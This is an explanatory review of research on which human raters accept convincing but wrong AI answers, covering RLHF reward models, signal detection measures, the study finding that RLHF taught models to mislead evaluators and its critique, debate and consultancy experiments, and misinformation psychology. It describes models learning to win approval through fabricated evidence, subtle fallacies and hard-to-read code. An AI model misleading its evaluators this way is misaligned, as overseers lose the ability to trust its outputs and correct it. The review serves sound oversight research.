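# Which evaluators are fooled by convincing but wrong model answers

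## What does it mean for an evaluator to be fooled, and how is it measured?

Companies that build AI chatbots train them partly on human judgement. Evaluators, also called raters or judges, read a model's answers and decide which are right, or which of two is better, and the company uses those decisions to adjust the model. Some wrong answers are convincing because the prose is fluent, the tone is confident, or the error takes an hour to check. An evaluator is fooled when they accept such an answer as right or rank it above a right one. The company then uses that mistaken decision in training as it would any other.

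Two bodies of research are relevant to whether some people are harder to fool than others. Psychologists have studied who believes false news and other misinformation. More recently, AI researchers have run experiments in which people judge a model's right and wrong answers. Comparing the two requires common terms for errors, traits and effect sizes.

### From rating to reward

The training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) describes in three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they collect human preferences, typically by showing a person two answers to the same prompt and recording which one the person chooses. They then train another model, the reward model, to predict such choices. Third, the language model generates new answers, the reward model scores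 them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The usual reward model gives each answer a single score. It calculates the probability that a person prefers one answer to another as 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)), where Δ is the first answer's score minus the second's. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The calculation doesn't include whether an answer was right. If evaluators tend to choose a confident wrong derivation over a hesitant right one, the best-fitting reward model scores confident derivations higher, and the language model can then get higher rewards for confident derivations on prompts that no evaluator saw.

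Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) argue in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that because the reward model learns human approval, a model can exploit any gap between what is good and what people rate as good. They class careless mistakes, from lack of time or attention, as tractable within RLHF. They class the problem that answers can mislead people as fundamental, meaning that a full remedy would need a different method. Wen and colleagues (2024), whose results *The Policy Cliff* (2025) summarises, provide some experimental support for this concern. They found that RLHF raised evaluators' ratings but did not improve true performance.

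Developers no longer rely on RLHF alone. When software can check an answer, as in much of mathematics and programming, they reward correctness directly. They still use human preferences where no such check exists, which is also where wrong answers are hardest to catch. Replacing human raters with an AI judge does not remove the problem. A model trained against such a judge can learn to make wrong answers more convincing without making them more accurate, according to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026).

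The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, treats this as an open problem. Its Alignment Project, an international fund of more than £15 million for research on AI alignment and control, lists "systematic human error" among the topics it aims to support. AISI's *Cognitive Science* agenda describes a setting in which a model produces text, code or actions whose quality is knowable in principle. Raters with less knowledge of the task than the model then state their preferences, and developers train the model on those preferences. These raters have idiosyncratic prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots.

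Rater errors are most harmful to a reward model when they are systematic, meaning that they lean the same way across raters, because collecting more of the same data then only reinforces them. Purely random errors would largely cancel over many thousands of comparisons, and the reward model would still learn roughly the right ordering. The ideas AISI would like researchers to test include pooling several raters' judgements, letting raters talk before they decide, giving them more time, and giving less weight to raters whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. Weighting raters this way makes sense only if they differ measurably in how well their confidence tracks their accuracy.

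### Four outcomes and two quantities

Suppose an evaluator sees one answer at a time and either accepts or rejects it. There are four possible outcomes.

| | Evaluator accepts | Evaluator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is right** | hit | miss |
| **Answer is wrong** | false positive | correct rejection |

Both kinds of error distort training. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that raters may mark down a correct answer because they cannot follow it, or just as easily reward a wrong one because it looks convincing.

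The hit rate is the share of right answers that an evaluator accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the evaluator accepts. The false positive rate is the most direct measure of how often wrong answers fool someone, but it is ambiguous. A person can keep it low by telling right from wrong, or by rejecting nearly everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first developed to study perception, separates these. Gawronski, Ng and Luke, in *Truth Sensitivity and Partisan Bias in Responses to Misinformation*, apply it to true and false political claims with two formulas:

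d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false positive rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false positive rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The formulas are based on a model in which each answer leaves the evaluator with some impression of how right it seems, right answers leave a stronger impression on average, and the evaluator accepts any answer whose impression passes a personal cut-off. Truth sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the typical impression from right answers and the typical impression from wrong ones. It is zero for an evaluator who accepts both at the same rate. The acceptance threshold, c, is the position of the cut-off, which is negative for an evaluator who accepts answers readily and positive for one who accepts them sparingly.

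Two raters can be almost equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones and still accept very different shares of wrong answers. Suppose rater A accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, while rater B accepts 60% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. A's false positive rate is three times B's, but A's z-values are 1.28 and 0.25, which give a d′ of about 1.03, and B's are 0.25 and −0.84, which give a d′ of about 1.09. The raters differ mainly in their thresholds, which are −0.77 for A and 0.29 for B. B accepts fewer wrong answers mainly because B accepts fewer answers of both kinds. If A changed only its threshold, so that it accepted 20% of wrong answers, it would accept about 57% of right ones, close to B's 60%. A rater who accepted 90% of right answers and only 20% of wrong ones would have a d′ of 2.12 and would be a better judge than either.

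Which of the two evaluators is more accurate depends on the share of answers that are right. If half the answers are right, B's verdicts are correct 70% of the time and A's 65%. If 80% are right, A's verdicts are correct 80% of the time and B's 64%.

The threshold also has no effect when the task is to choose between two answers, as it usually is in RLHF, because the evaluator has to prefer one of them. Under the theory's standard assumptions, A would pick the right answer over a wrong one about 77% of the time and B about 78%. A company that chose raters for such comparisons by their false positive rates would strongly favour B but gain almost no accuracy.

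General suspicion is therefore a poor substitute for discernment, the ability to tell true from false. Gawronski, Nahon and Ng give an example in *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*. Americans judged fairly accurately whether political claims were true. When participants were asked whether they would share the claims, they said yes much less often, but about as often for false claims as for true ones. Researchers can distinguish suspicion from discernment only if they show people both right and wrong material.

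A single threshold may not be enough to describe how a person judges claims. Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, add a separate factor called myside bias, which is people's tendency to accept claims more readily when they agree with their views. This bias can make people vulnerable to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

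### The traits and their tests

**Cognitive reflection** is the tendency to check and overrule a tempting first answer. The Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), which Shane Frederick introduced in 2005, consists of short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and people are asked for the price of the ball. Most people say 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. Meyer, Attali and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait*, gave an eight-item version of the test to 4,407 people. On a similar problem about a drill and a hammer, 26% answered correctly and 67% gave the tempting wrong answer.

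Psychologists disagree about what a CRT score means, because the problems require arithmetic as well as doubting one's first answer. Sinayev and Peters (2015), in *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making*, concluded that the test measures calculation more than reflection. Meyer and colleagues, including two researchers who had called the CRT just a maths test, compared it with eight ordinary maths problems of similar difficulty. Scores on the two correlated at 0.75, but the CRT better predicted people's beliefs, their choices about risk and delay, and their performance on trick questions without maths. The team also told participants which items they had missed and let them try again. The average score rose from 2.7 to 3.9 out of eight, so some errors came from not stopping to check, but most remained even when people knew they were wrong. This matters for evaluators because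 someone who can catch a model's mistake by doing the arithmetic may have no such advantage with a bad legal argument.

**Need for cognition** is how much a person enjoys and seeks out effortful thinking. Frederick proposed the CRT as a behavioural measure of it, but researchers normally use a questionnaire that goes back to Cacioppo and Petty (1982). People rate how well statements describe them, such as that they prefer complex problems to simple ones.

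**Actively open-minded thinking** is the disposition to look for evidence against one's own view and to revise it. *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* (Stanovich and Toplak, 2023) recommends a 13-item questionnaire to measure it. Agreeing that "People should always take into consideration evidence that goes against their opinions" raises the score, and agreeing that "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness" lowers it. The questionnaire measures which standards of thinking people endorse, which they may not follow in practice.

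**Fluid intelligence** is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Short timed tests measure it with questions such as finding the next number in the series 3, 6, 12, 24. In experiments on how people use a chatbot's answers, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave participants two minutes to answer 13 such questions.

**Bullshit receptivity**, a standard term in psychology, is the tendency to find depth in sentences that have none. Pennycook and colleagues (2015) had people rate the profundity of grammatical but empty statements such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena". Of the measures here, this is perhaps the closest to reading a fluent but empty model answer. A high score could come from weak discernment or from a readiness to accept anything, and Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, tested how receptivity relates to both truth sensitivity and acceptance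 threshold.

**Trust in AI** is an attitude relevant to deference, which means accepting the model's answer because the model gave it. Shaw and Nave measured trust with three questionnaire items, and scales of this kind typically include questions about whether a system is reliable. High trust isn't a defect if the model is nearly always right. Trust is the least trait-like item on the list because experience with a particular model can change it.

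These measures overlap little. Shaw and Nave found no correlation stronger than 0.19, positive or negative, between any two of trust in AI, need for cognition, fluid intelligence and dislike of ambiguity, so a rater who scores high on one may well be average on the others.

### Knowledge, training and circumstances

In this literature, a trait is something that a person carries from one task to the next and that changes slowly. An evaluator's error rate also depends on things such as knowledge and training, which a careless study could mistake for traits. A nurse who rejects a wrong dosage, for example, may simply know the right one. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a chatbot had outperformed both the chatbot and people working alone. It concluded that the participants' knowledge of facts the model lacked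 had probably contributed to this result. Training changes how people go about the task. In their own experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave every participant advice on questioning a model, such as asking it for specific facts before asking for its overall answer.

Circumstances such as time pressure, pay and fatigue can also affect whether an evaluator is fooled. Casper and colleagues note that companies often pay evaluators by the example, which rewards haste. Shaw and Nave separated circumstances from traits by measuring traits after the main task, varying time pressure in one experiment, and varying payment and feedback in another. The distinction matters to a company because it has to find people with the right trait but can give all its existing raters more time.

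A trait can also be associated with better performance without protecting people from being misled. For example, people with high fluid intelligence may solve more problems whether or not a chatbot has misled them. A trait is a moderator if it changes the size of an effect, for instance if a model's wrong answer reduces the performance of high scorers less than that of low scorers. The claim that some people are harder to fool requires evidence of moderation.

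### Reading the effect sizes

A correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1 and describes how closely two scores move together. Recchia and colleagues had 192 people use a chatbot to answer hard questions, and accuracy correlated with numeracy at 0.25 and with a test of logical syllogisms at 0.15. Squaring r gives the share of variation that two scores have in common, here about 6% and 2%. If the scores follow a bell curve, an r of 0.25 means that about 58 of every 100 people in the upper half for numeracy would also be in the upper half for accuracy, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated. Estimates from a sample this size are also imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval around 0.15 runs from roughly 0.01 to 0.29.

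Other studies report how much an outcome changes per standard deviation of a trait. A person one standard deviation above the average scores higher than about 84% of people. Shaw and Nave report such results as odds ratios. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, and an odds ratio is the factor by which the odds change. Suppose the odds ratio for accepting a wrong answer is 0.5 per standard deviation of some trait. If the average person accepts the answer 50% of the time, a person one standard deviation higher accepts it 33% of the time. If the average person's rate is 80%, the higher scorer's is 67%, and if it is 10%, the higher scorer's is about 5%. The same odds ratio can therefore mean a drop of 17, 13 or 5 percentage points, so it is hard to interpret without the starting rate. Shaw and Nave's ratios also come from models that allow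 each participant a separate baseline, which tends to put the ratios further from 1 than a simple comparison of groups would.

Effects are easier to use when stated in percentage points per standard deviation. If the average evaluator accepts 40% of wrong answers and each additional standard deviation of a trait lowers that by 5 points, an evaluator at the 84th percentile on the trait accepts 35% and one at the 16th accepts 45%.

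## How often do convincing wrong answers win approval?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured how often people accept a model's wrong answers before and after RLHF. They chose two tasks with known correct answers so they could score the evaluators as well as the models.

The reading task came from QuALITY, a dataset of questions about long passages. A model picked one of two answers and argued for it. Evaluators saw the passage and the argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, taken from the APPS dataset, a model wrote a Python program. Evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct and could run it on their own test cases.

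The evaluators had relevant skills and were paid more for correct verdicts, $3 instead of $1.50 in the reading task. For reading, the team hired 35 native English speakers through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. For programming, it hired 10 computer science and electronic engineering students with Python experience.

Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One was trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two models' answers. The researchers rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

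| Task and reward | False positive rate before RLHF | False positive rate after RLHF | Evaluators' overall error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for reading and 18.3 for programming (the paper's abstract writes these as percentages). That is a relative increase of about 60% in both cases. Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 points, while the models' correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators made more errors than they would have by guessing at random.

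Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after RLHF, and they spent slightly longer on the programs that models wrote after it, so less effort doesn't explain the change. When the team instead rewarded models for being correct, false positives rose much less.

### A dispute about the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report problems they found in this experiment's code while trying to build on it. In the reading task, the training software cut each story off after a few hundred words. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged that in about 86–88% of cases the text that was left was too short to settle the question. The reward model saw no story at all. The language model therefore usually had no way to find the right answer, and the reward model had no way to reward it, but a plausible argument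 could still score well. In the programming task, the software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. It also limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read.

The reviewers reran one of the three experiments, the reading task with the general reward model, without human evaluators. With the original code, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, as in the original experiment. They then gave both models the whole story instead of a shortened one, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the new model and prompts, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. The missing text therefore doesn't fully explain the original result, and the reviewers didn't establish whether the new model or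 the new prompts made the difference.

Wen told the reviewers that withholding the story from the reward model was deliberate, because human judges in earlier experiments had not read it either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help, such as quotations that software had checked against the story. They also complain that the paper never mentions these choices, which is not quite fair, because an appendix lists the task-specific reward model's inputs and the story is not among them.

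The reviewers consider it clear in theory that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead people, and they note that this has happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback. But they argue that the experiment shows little about how strongly this incentive affects models in standard RLHF with hired evaluators, and they think the effects it found are probably inflated.

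This criticism doesn't invalidate the measurements of human evaluators. Evaluators who could see the passage accepted 65–70% of wrong answers from models that had learned to sound right. The rates before RLHF, between 30% and 47%, don't depend on the disputed training runs. But the study no longer supports an estimate of how much ordinary RLHF raises these rates. The programming result is uncertain because the reviewers did not rerun it and the cuts there were less severe.

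### Advisors who argue for the wrong answer

Earlier experiments made wrong answers convincing on purpose. In consultancy, a judge who has not read a story questions an advisor who has, and the advisor argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF and compared it with debate, in which two advisors argue for opposite answers. Their 19 participants, mostly student debaters at New York University, served as both advisors and judges. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. In consultancies, human advisors who argued for the wrong answer deceived judges 40% of the time. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, did so only 13% of the time because it argued badly for answers that the story gave evidence against.

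Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used more persuasive AI advisors in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their system wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model picked the one most likely to convince a judge. Human judges reached 88% accuracy with debate and 78% with consultancy.

Khan and colleagues also found that judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. Choosing from more versions helped consultants more when they were defending the wrong answer, perhaps because models already argued well for right ones. This finding comes from an AI judge, however, and the evidence from people is thinner. Weaker models were less persuasive to Khan's human judges, but the team tested them on different questions. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, accuracy was 80% with GPT-4 as consultant and 74% with the more skilful human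 consultants. With fewer than 100 sessions of each kind, that difference is too small to be conclusive.

Results from 2025 suggest that newer models deceive people more easily, at least on subjects where people already have opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 Americans judge claims about COVID-19 with the help of GPT-4o. Final accuracy was 70% after debate and 60% after consultancy. In consultancy, the share of correct judgements rose from 62% to 84% when the consultant argued for the right answer, but fell from 61% to 37% when it argued for the wrong one. About half the judges who started with the right answer abandoned it after talking to a consultant that argued for the wrong one.

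*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports a similar effect in a quiz. People scored 62.4% when a human persuader argued for wrong answers, 7.8 points below people who took the quiz alone. Scores were lower still when the persuader was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some newer work on debate, such as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), uses weaker AI models as judges, so it can't show which people are easier to fool.

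### What makes a wrong answer convincing

Wen and colleagues examined the answers that had misled people. Their reading-comprehension model's answers contained invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but afterwards that evidence was more relevant and sometimes included statistics. The answers after RLHF also defended one side throughout and contained subtler fallacies. Earlier answers might begin by defending one side and end by defending the other, which evaluators noticed.

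The wrong programs became harder to read, with fewer functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on running tests. One evaluator wrote four tests, saw the program pass them all and rated it certainly correct, although it passed only 26.8% of the dataset's own tests.

**References and quotations** seem to win much unearned approval. When Khan and colleagues surveyed their judges, 81% of those who replied said they relied mostly on quotations. Software had verified these quotations, but a consultant could still mislead by leaving out passages that counted against its answer. Failure to draw out such passages contributed to 74% of judges' mistakes in Khan's consultancies and 52% in the consultancies with human consultants in an earlier study by Michael and colleagues. That study attributed only 8% of the mistakes in those consultancies to rhetoric and style. Its consultants also quoted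 more of the story per round than two debaters did together, yet judges were less accurate with consultants, so the amount of quotation was a poor guide to who was right.

Length has a less certain effect. In a 2023 study by Kabir and colleagues, cited by Wen and colleagues, people approved flawed answers that were wordy. An AI judge in Khan's experiments also preferred longer arguments. Yet Khan's human judges were 86% to 92% accurate in a series of debate experiments, including one that compared arguments of about 100 words with arguments of more than 300. Length may mislead judges less when an opponent can point out errors than when a single answer goes unchallenged.

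Denser tasks may make evaluators more likely to judge answers by appearance. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues had people assess several chatbots over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, evaluators relied more on surface cues, and they missed errors because of fluent wording, orderly structure and plausible-looking citations. But the team changed both the tasks and the scoring method between rounds, so density may not be the only cause.

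Hosking and colleagues (2023) found that people approve flawed answers when the answers are assertive. Wen and colleagues cite this finding, along with other work showing the same for flattering answers. Their own experiment does not isolate the effect of tone, because RLHF changed the answers' evidence, logic and wording together.

### How much do individual judges differ?

These averages could arise because everyone is fooled about equally often, or because some people are fooled constantly and others hardly at all. The experiments provide only limited evidence about which is closer to the truth.

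Wen and colleagues report that error rates rose after RLHF for 71% and 76% of evaluators in the two reading experiments and for 90% in programming. They do not report how much false positive rates varied between evaluators. The evaluators whose error rates did not rise may have been harder to fool, or they may have had easier questions. In programming, two evaluators' verdicts on the same program correlated at 0.63, so evaluators did disagree, but this doesn't show whether the same people kept making the mistakes. Wen and colleagues list the lack of evaluators with varying abilities as a limitation.

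In the debates between humans that Michael and colleagues studied, judges were right 84% of the time on average. The top half of judges were right at least 90% of the time, and the best two were right in all 36 debates they judged between them. Luck could explain some of these high scores. A judge with a true accuracy of 84% would get 18 debates in a row right about 4% of the time, so one perfect score among 19 judges would not be surprising. The paper gives no such figures for consultancy, where judges were easier to mislead.

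Khan and colleagues plot each judge's accuracy and describe the variation as very high when the consultant was wrong, and much lower when the consultant was right or an opponent was present. This pattern would be expected if people differ in how easily a wrong answer fools them. But each of the 21 judges faced only about 11 wrong consultants. If every judge had a true accuracy of 70%, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. The text doesn't give the observed spread for comparison.

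In the quiz study, accuracy under deceptive human persuasion had a standard deviation of 29.1 points. This figure reflects lasting differences between people, luck, and differences in how much people knew before anyone tried to persuade them.

Rahman and colleagues compare groups instead of individuals. Half their judges held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half were sceptical of them. By their session counts, mainstream judges sided with a wrong consultant 71% of the time and a right one 86% of the time. For sceptical judges, the figures were 53% and 82%. Truth sensitivity was therefore about 0.5 for the mainstream group and 0.8 for the sceptics, so in these sessions the sceptics were better at telling right consultants from wrong ones, not just harder to persuade. However, the overall difference in accuracy between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.11), and the main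 results do not include how much judges differed within each group.

Screening probably made the judges in some of these studies more alike than ordinary raters. Wen and colleagues dropped 10 of their 45 judges for the reading task after a training phase, particularly those who agreed blindly with the model. Khan and colleagues cut 30 judges to 21 based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions. Both teams may therefore have removed some of the most easily fooled people, which would lower the average false positive rate and hide some of the variation that a trait might explain.

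None of these experiments tested whether thinking style or reasoning ability predicts who accepts a wrong answer. Recchia and colleagues did measure such traits. They wanted to use the most successful judges' methods to improve feedback for training.

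## Who believes false news, and does that carry over to model answers?

Misinformation researchers have tested many more traits, on many more people, than researchers who study model answers. In the standard misinformation experiment, people read true and false news headlines and judge whether each is accurate, which measures both truth sensitivity and the acceptance threshold.

### What 31 headline experiments found

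*Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) pooled the raw data from 31 such experiments in the United States, with 256,337 judgements by 11,561 people. Participants correctly judged 68.5% of true headlines and 67.2% of false ones, so they believed about a third of the false headlines. They leaned towards answering "true" in some experiments and "false" in others, but on average they leaned neither way.

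The team fitted one statistical model to all the judgements to estimate the effect of each factor with the others held constant. The average d′ was 1.19. In the table, "high" and "low" mean one standard deviation above and below the average, which for age is about 57 and 26. A positive change in threshold means people were more reluctant to accept headlines of either kind.

| Factor | Comparison | Change in truth sensitivity (d′) | Change in threshold (c) |
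|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical thinking (CRT) | high against low | +0.66 | +0.19 |
| Age | older against younger | +0.38 | +0.19 |
| Politics | Republicans against Democrats | −0.42 | −0.12 |
| Education | high against low | no clear effect (+0.07) | −0.10 |
| Gender | women against men | no clear effect (+0.01) | +0.07 |
| Partisan fit of the headline | high against low | no clear effect (+0.10) | −0.29 |
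| Familiarity of the headline | seen before against new | no clear effect (+0.16) | −1.03 |

Analytical thinking had the largest effect on truth sensitivity. For an otherwise average person and headline, the estimates imply that a high scorer on the CRT accepts about 19% of false headlines and 74% of true ones, while a low scorer accepts 36% and 69%. The raw difference between groups would be somewhat smaller, because the model allows for separate baselines. Eight of the experiments had no CRT scores, so the team used the average score for them.

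The same calculation for age gives false positive rates of about 21% for 57-year-olds and 33% for 26-year-olds, with no difference on true headlines. Sultan and colleagues don't know whether older people do better because they have accumulated more knowledge, because they are more interested in news, or for some other reason. They also warn that older people who join online studies are probably more comfortable using the internet than others their age.

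The evidence on education is less settled. People with more schooling were slightly more likely to accept headlines and not clearly better at judging them. *Susceptibility to misinformation about COVID-19 around the world* (2020) likewise found almost no benefit from education in five countries. But a large international study that Dolan (2025) describes in *Gen Z and conservatives show higher misinformation susceptibility, large-scale study finds* linked less education to greater susceptibility. The COVID-19 study also suggests that older people don't have an advantage everywhere. They were less susceptible in four of the countries but slightly more susceptible in Mexico.

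One of the largest differences was between recruitment sources. Participants recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, had a d′ 0.60 higher than participants recruited through Lucid, a supplier of survey respondents. That difference is nearly as large as the one between high and low CRT scorers. The two platforms were used in different experiments, so differences between the participants may not explain the whole gap, but where a company recruits its raters could matter about as much as their CRT scores.

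### Fifteen traits, few of them useful

The meta-analysis covers only one thinking style, but Hubeny and colleagues measured 15 traits and then had people judge 80 statements, half of them true. The first study tested 274 Americans on political headlines, and the second tested 222 people, mostly British, on claims about COVID-19 vaccines. In both studies, four traits predicted truth sensitivity, the ability to tell true statements from false ones.

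| Trait | Correlation with truth sensitivity (politics, vaccines) | Correlation with false positive rate (politics, vaccines) |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive reflection | 0.30, 0.32 | −0.19, −0.27 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.28, 0.37 | −0.31, −0.36 |
| Bullshit receptivity | −0.25, −0.22 | 0.29, 0.24 |
| Conspiracy mentality | −0.14, −0.48 | 0.31, 0.39 |

The average participant accepted 28% of the false political headlines and 24% of the false vaccine claims. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on actively open-minded thinking accepted four to five percentage points fewer false statements, and those who scored one standard deviation higher on cognitive reflection accepted about three points fewer.

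The four traits probably overlap in how they protect people from false news. When Hubeny and colleagues modelled what the measures had in common, a single factor, which they call reflective open-mindedness, predicted truth sensitivity in both studies. The additional effects of the individual traits did not replicate. A company that had tested raters on one trait would therefore learn less than it might expect from testing the other three.

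Most of the other traits had no reliable effect. These included self-esteem, the need to belong, intellectual humility and all the Big Five personality dimensions, such as conscientiousness and openness. Grandiose narcissism was linked with truth sensitivity in the vaccine study, but the link faded once the researchers controlled for people's attitudes to vaccines.

Truth sensitivity was also often not the main reason people accepted falsehoods. To avoid circular results, Hubeny and colleagues used half of each person's answers to predict the other half. For political headlines, the acceptance threshold was the strongest predictor (standardised coefficients between −0.49 and −0.67, against −0.14 to −0.32 for truth sensitivity). For vaccine claims, myside bias was the strongest in three of four analyses. No trait reliably predicted either the threshold or myside bias. Six traits correlated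 weakly with the threshold in the first study, and none did in the second. This may be partly because thresholds varied only half as much between people in the second study, which left less variation for any trait to predict.

Joey George studied need for cognition, which was not among the 15, in 508 American adults who judged whether health-related social media posts were honest (Dolan, 2025, *New study links cognitive style to health misinformation detection*). People high in need for cognition were correct about 70% of the time, and people low in it about 60%. However, the trait made a difference for only 35% of the posts. Politics mattered for another 15%, all about COVID-19, and neither mattered for the remaining half. The average advantage of ten points may therefore come from a large advantage on some posts and none on most.

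### The dispute over lazy and motivated thinking

Psychologists disagree about whether more reflective people are more or less likely to believe false news that favours their own side. Pennycook and Rand (2019), in *Lazy, not biased*, argue that people believe false news because they don't stop to think, whichever party it favours, so more reflective people should believe it less. The rival view, motivated reflection, is that good reasoners use their skill to defend what their group believes, so they should be more likely to believe false news that favours their side.

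The best-known evidence for the second is *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (Kahan, Dawson and colleagues, 2013). The researchers showed 1,111 American adults a table of results from an invented experiment and asked what it proved. The correct reading required comparing ratios, and the numbers were chosen so that the usual shortcuts gave the wrong answer. When the table was about a skin cream, numerate people did much better than others. When the same numbers were about a ban on carrying concealed handguns, people's answers split along political lines, and the split was widest among the most numerate. Kahan and colleagues' explanation is that being wrong about gun control has no consequences for a private citizen, but breaking with friends and colleagues may have serious ones.

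In two samples totalling 3,446 people, Pennycook and Rand found that people who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test were not more likely to believe fake headlines that favoured their own side. Higher scorers were better at telling real headlines from fake ones (r = 0.27 and 0.22). Among supporters of Hillary Clinton, they gave less credence to fake headlines that favoured Democrats (r = −0.25 and −0.20). Among supporters of Donald Trump, the correlations for fake headlines that favoured Republicans were weaker (r = −0.08 and −0.14), and the first was not statistically significant.

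Later work has mostly gone against Kahan's result. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, repeated the table task on five contentious issues with a large, nationally representative sample. People read the table more accurately when the result suited their politics, but numerate people were more accurate whether or not the result suited them. *Motivated reasoning about climate change* (2024) also found that people favoured results that matched their attitudes. Need for cognition did not change the strength of this bias, and the evidence on numeracy was inconclusive. The review *Distractions, analytical thinking and falling for fake news* (2023) lists studies that agree with Pennycook and Rand, but also one, by Calvillo and Smelter, that found the opposite.

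Researchers disagree partly about what counts as bias. Pennycook and Rand tested whether people are worse at telling true headlines from false ones when the headlines favor their own political side, and found that they are slightly better. But a partisan can tell true from false equally well on both sides and still demand less evidence before believing headlines that favor their own. Gawronski and colleagues describe a reanalysis of Pennycook and Rand's data that measures this threshold for belief separately from the ability to tell true from false. Reflective people were better at telling true from false, as the laziness account predicts, and participants in general had a much lower threshold for headlines that favored their side, as the motivational account predicts. In Gawronski's own four experiments, with 2,423 people, this partisan difference in thresholds predicted belief in falsehoods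 better than the ability to tell true from false did.

The meta-analysis supports the same reading. When a headline suited their party, readers had a lower threshold for calling it true, with no clear change in truth sensitivity. The threshold fell more for people with high CRT scores, a pattern called motivated reflection, but the effect is small and Sultan and colleagues advise caution about it. Their estimates imply that high scorers are still harder to fool, whichever party a false headline suits. High scorers accept about 23% of false headlines that suit their party and 15% of those that go against it, while low scorers accept about 39% and 33%.

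The pooled data cover headlines and the CRT, so they can't show whether numerate people misread statistical tables to fit their politics. People have also often already seen the headlines that favor their side, and familiarity alone may account for some of the apparent partisanship.

### From headlines to model answers

A headline makes a claim in one sentence without arguing for it, so the reader can do little except check whether it fits with what they already know. A model's answer is usually right, and it may run to several paragraphs and give reasons for its claims. Whether findings about false news carry over to model answers therefore has to be judged one finding at a time.

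Cognitive reflection seems to help largely by leading people to reject claims that sound far-fetched. Pennycook and Rand had one group of people rate how likely 44 political headlines were to be true, then compared those ratings with how much other participants believed each headline. More reflective participants believed implausible headlines less than others did and plausible ones more. The correlation between a headline's plausibility and this difference in belief was about 0.8 among both Clinton and Trump supporters. This habit served reflective people well because the implausible headlines were mostly false. But when training has made a model persuasive, as in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, its wrong answers are plausible, so reflective raters could be no better than others at rejecting them, or even slightly more likely to accept them. The evidence that they would be more likely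 to accept them is weak, because Pennycook and Rand did this analysis after the fact and had few highly plausible headlines.

Research on logic problems, cited by Pennycook and Rand, gives a reason to expect the opposite. When a valid conclusion sounds implausible, people with high CRT scores are less likely to be misled by how it sounds. Reflective people may therefore rely on plausibility only when they can't check the reasoning. If so, cognitive reflection should help most with errors that raters can find in the material they have, such as a slip in arithmetic, two steps that contradict each other, or a claim that the supplied passage refutes. It should help least with invented facts that they can't check.

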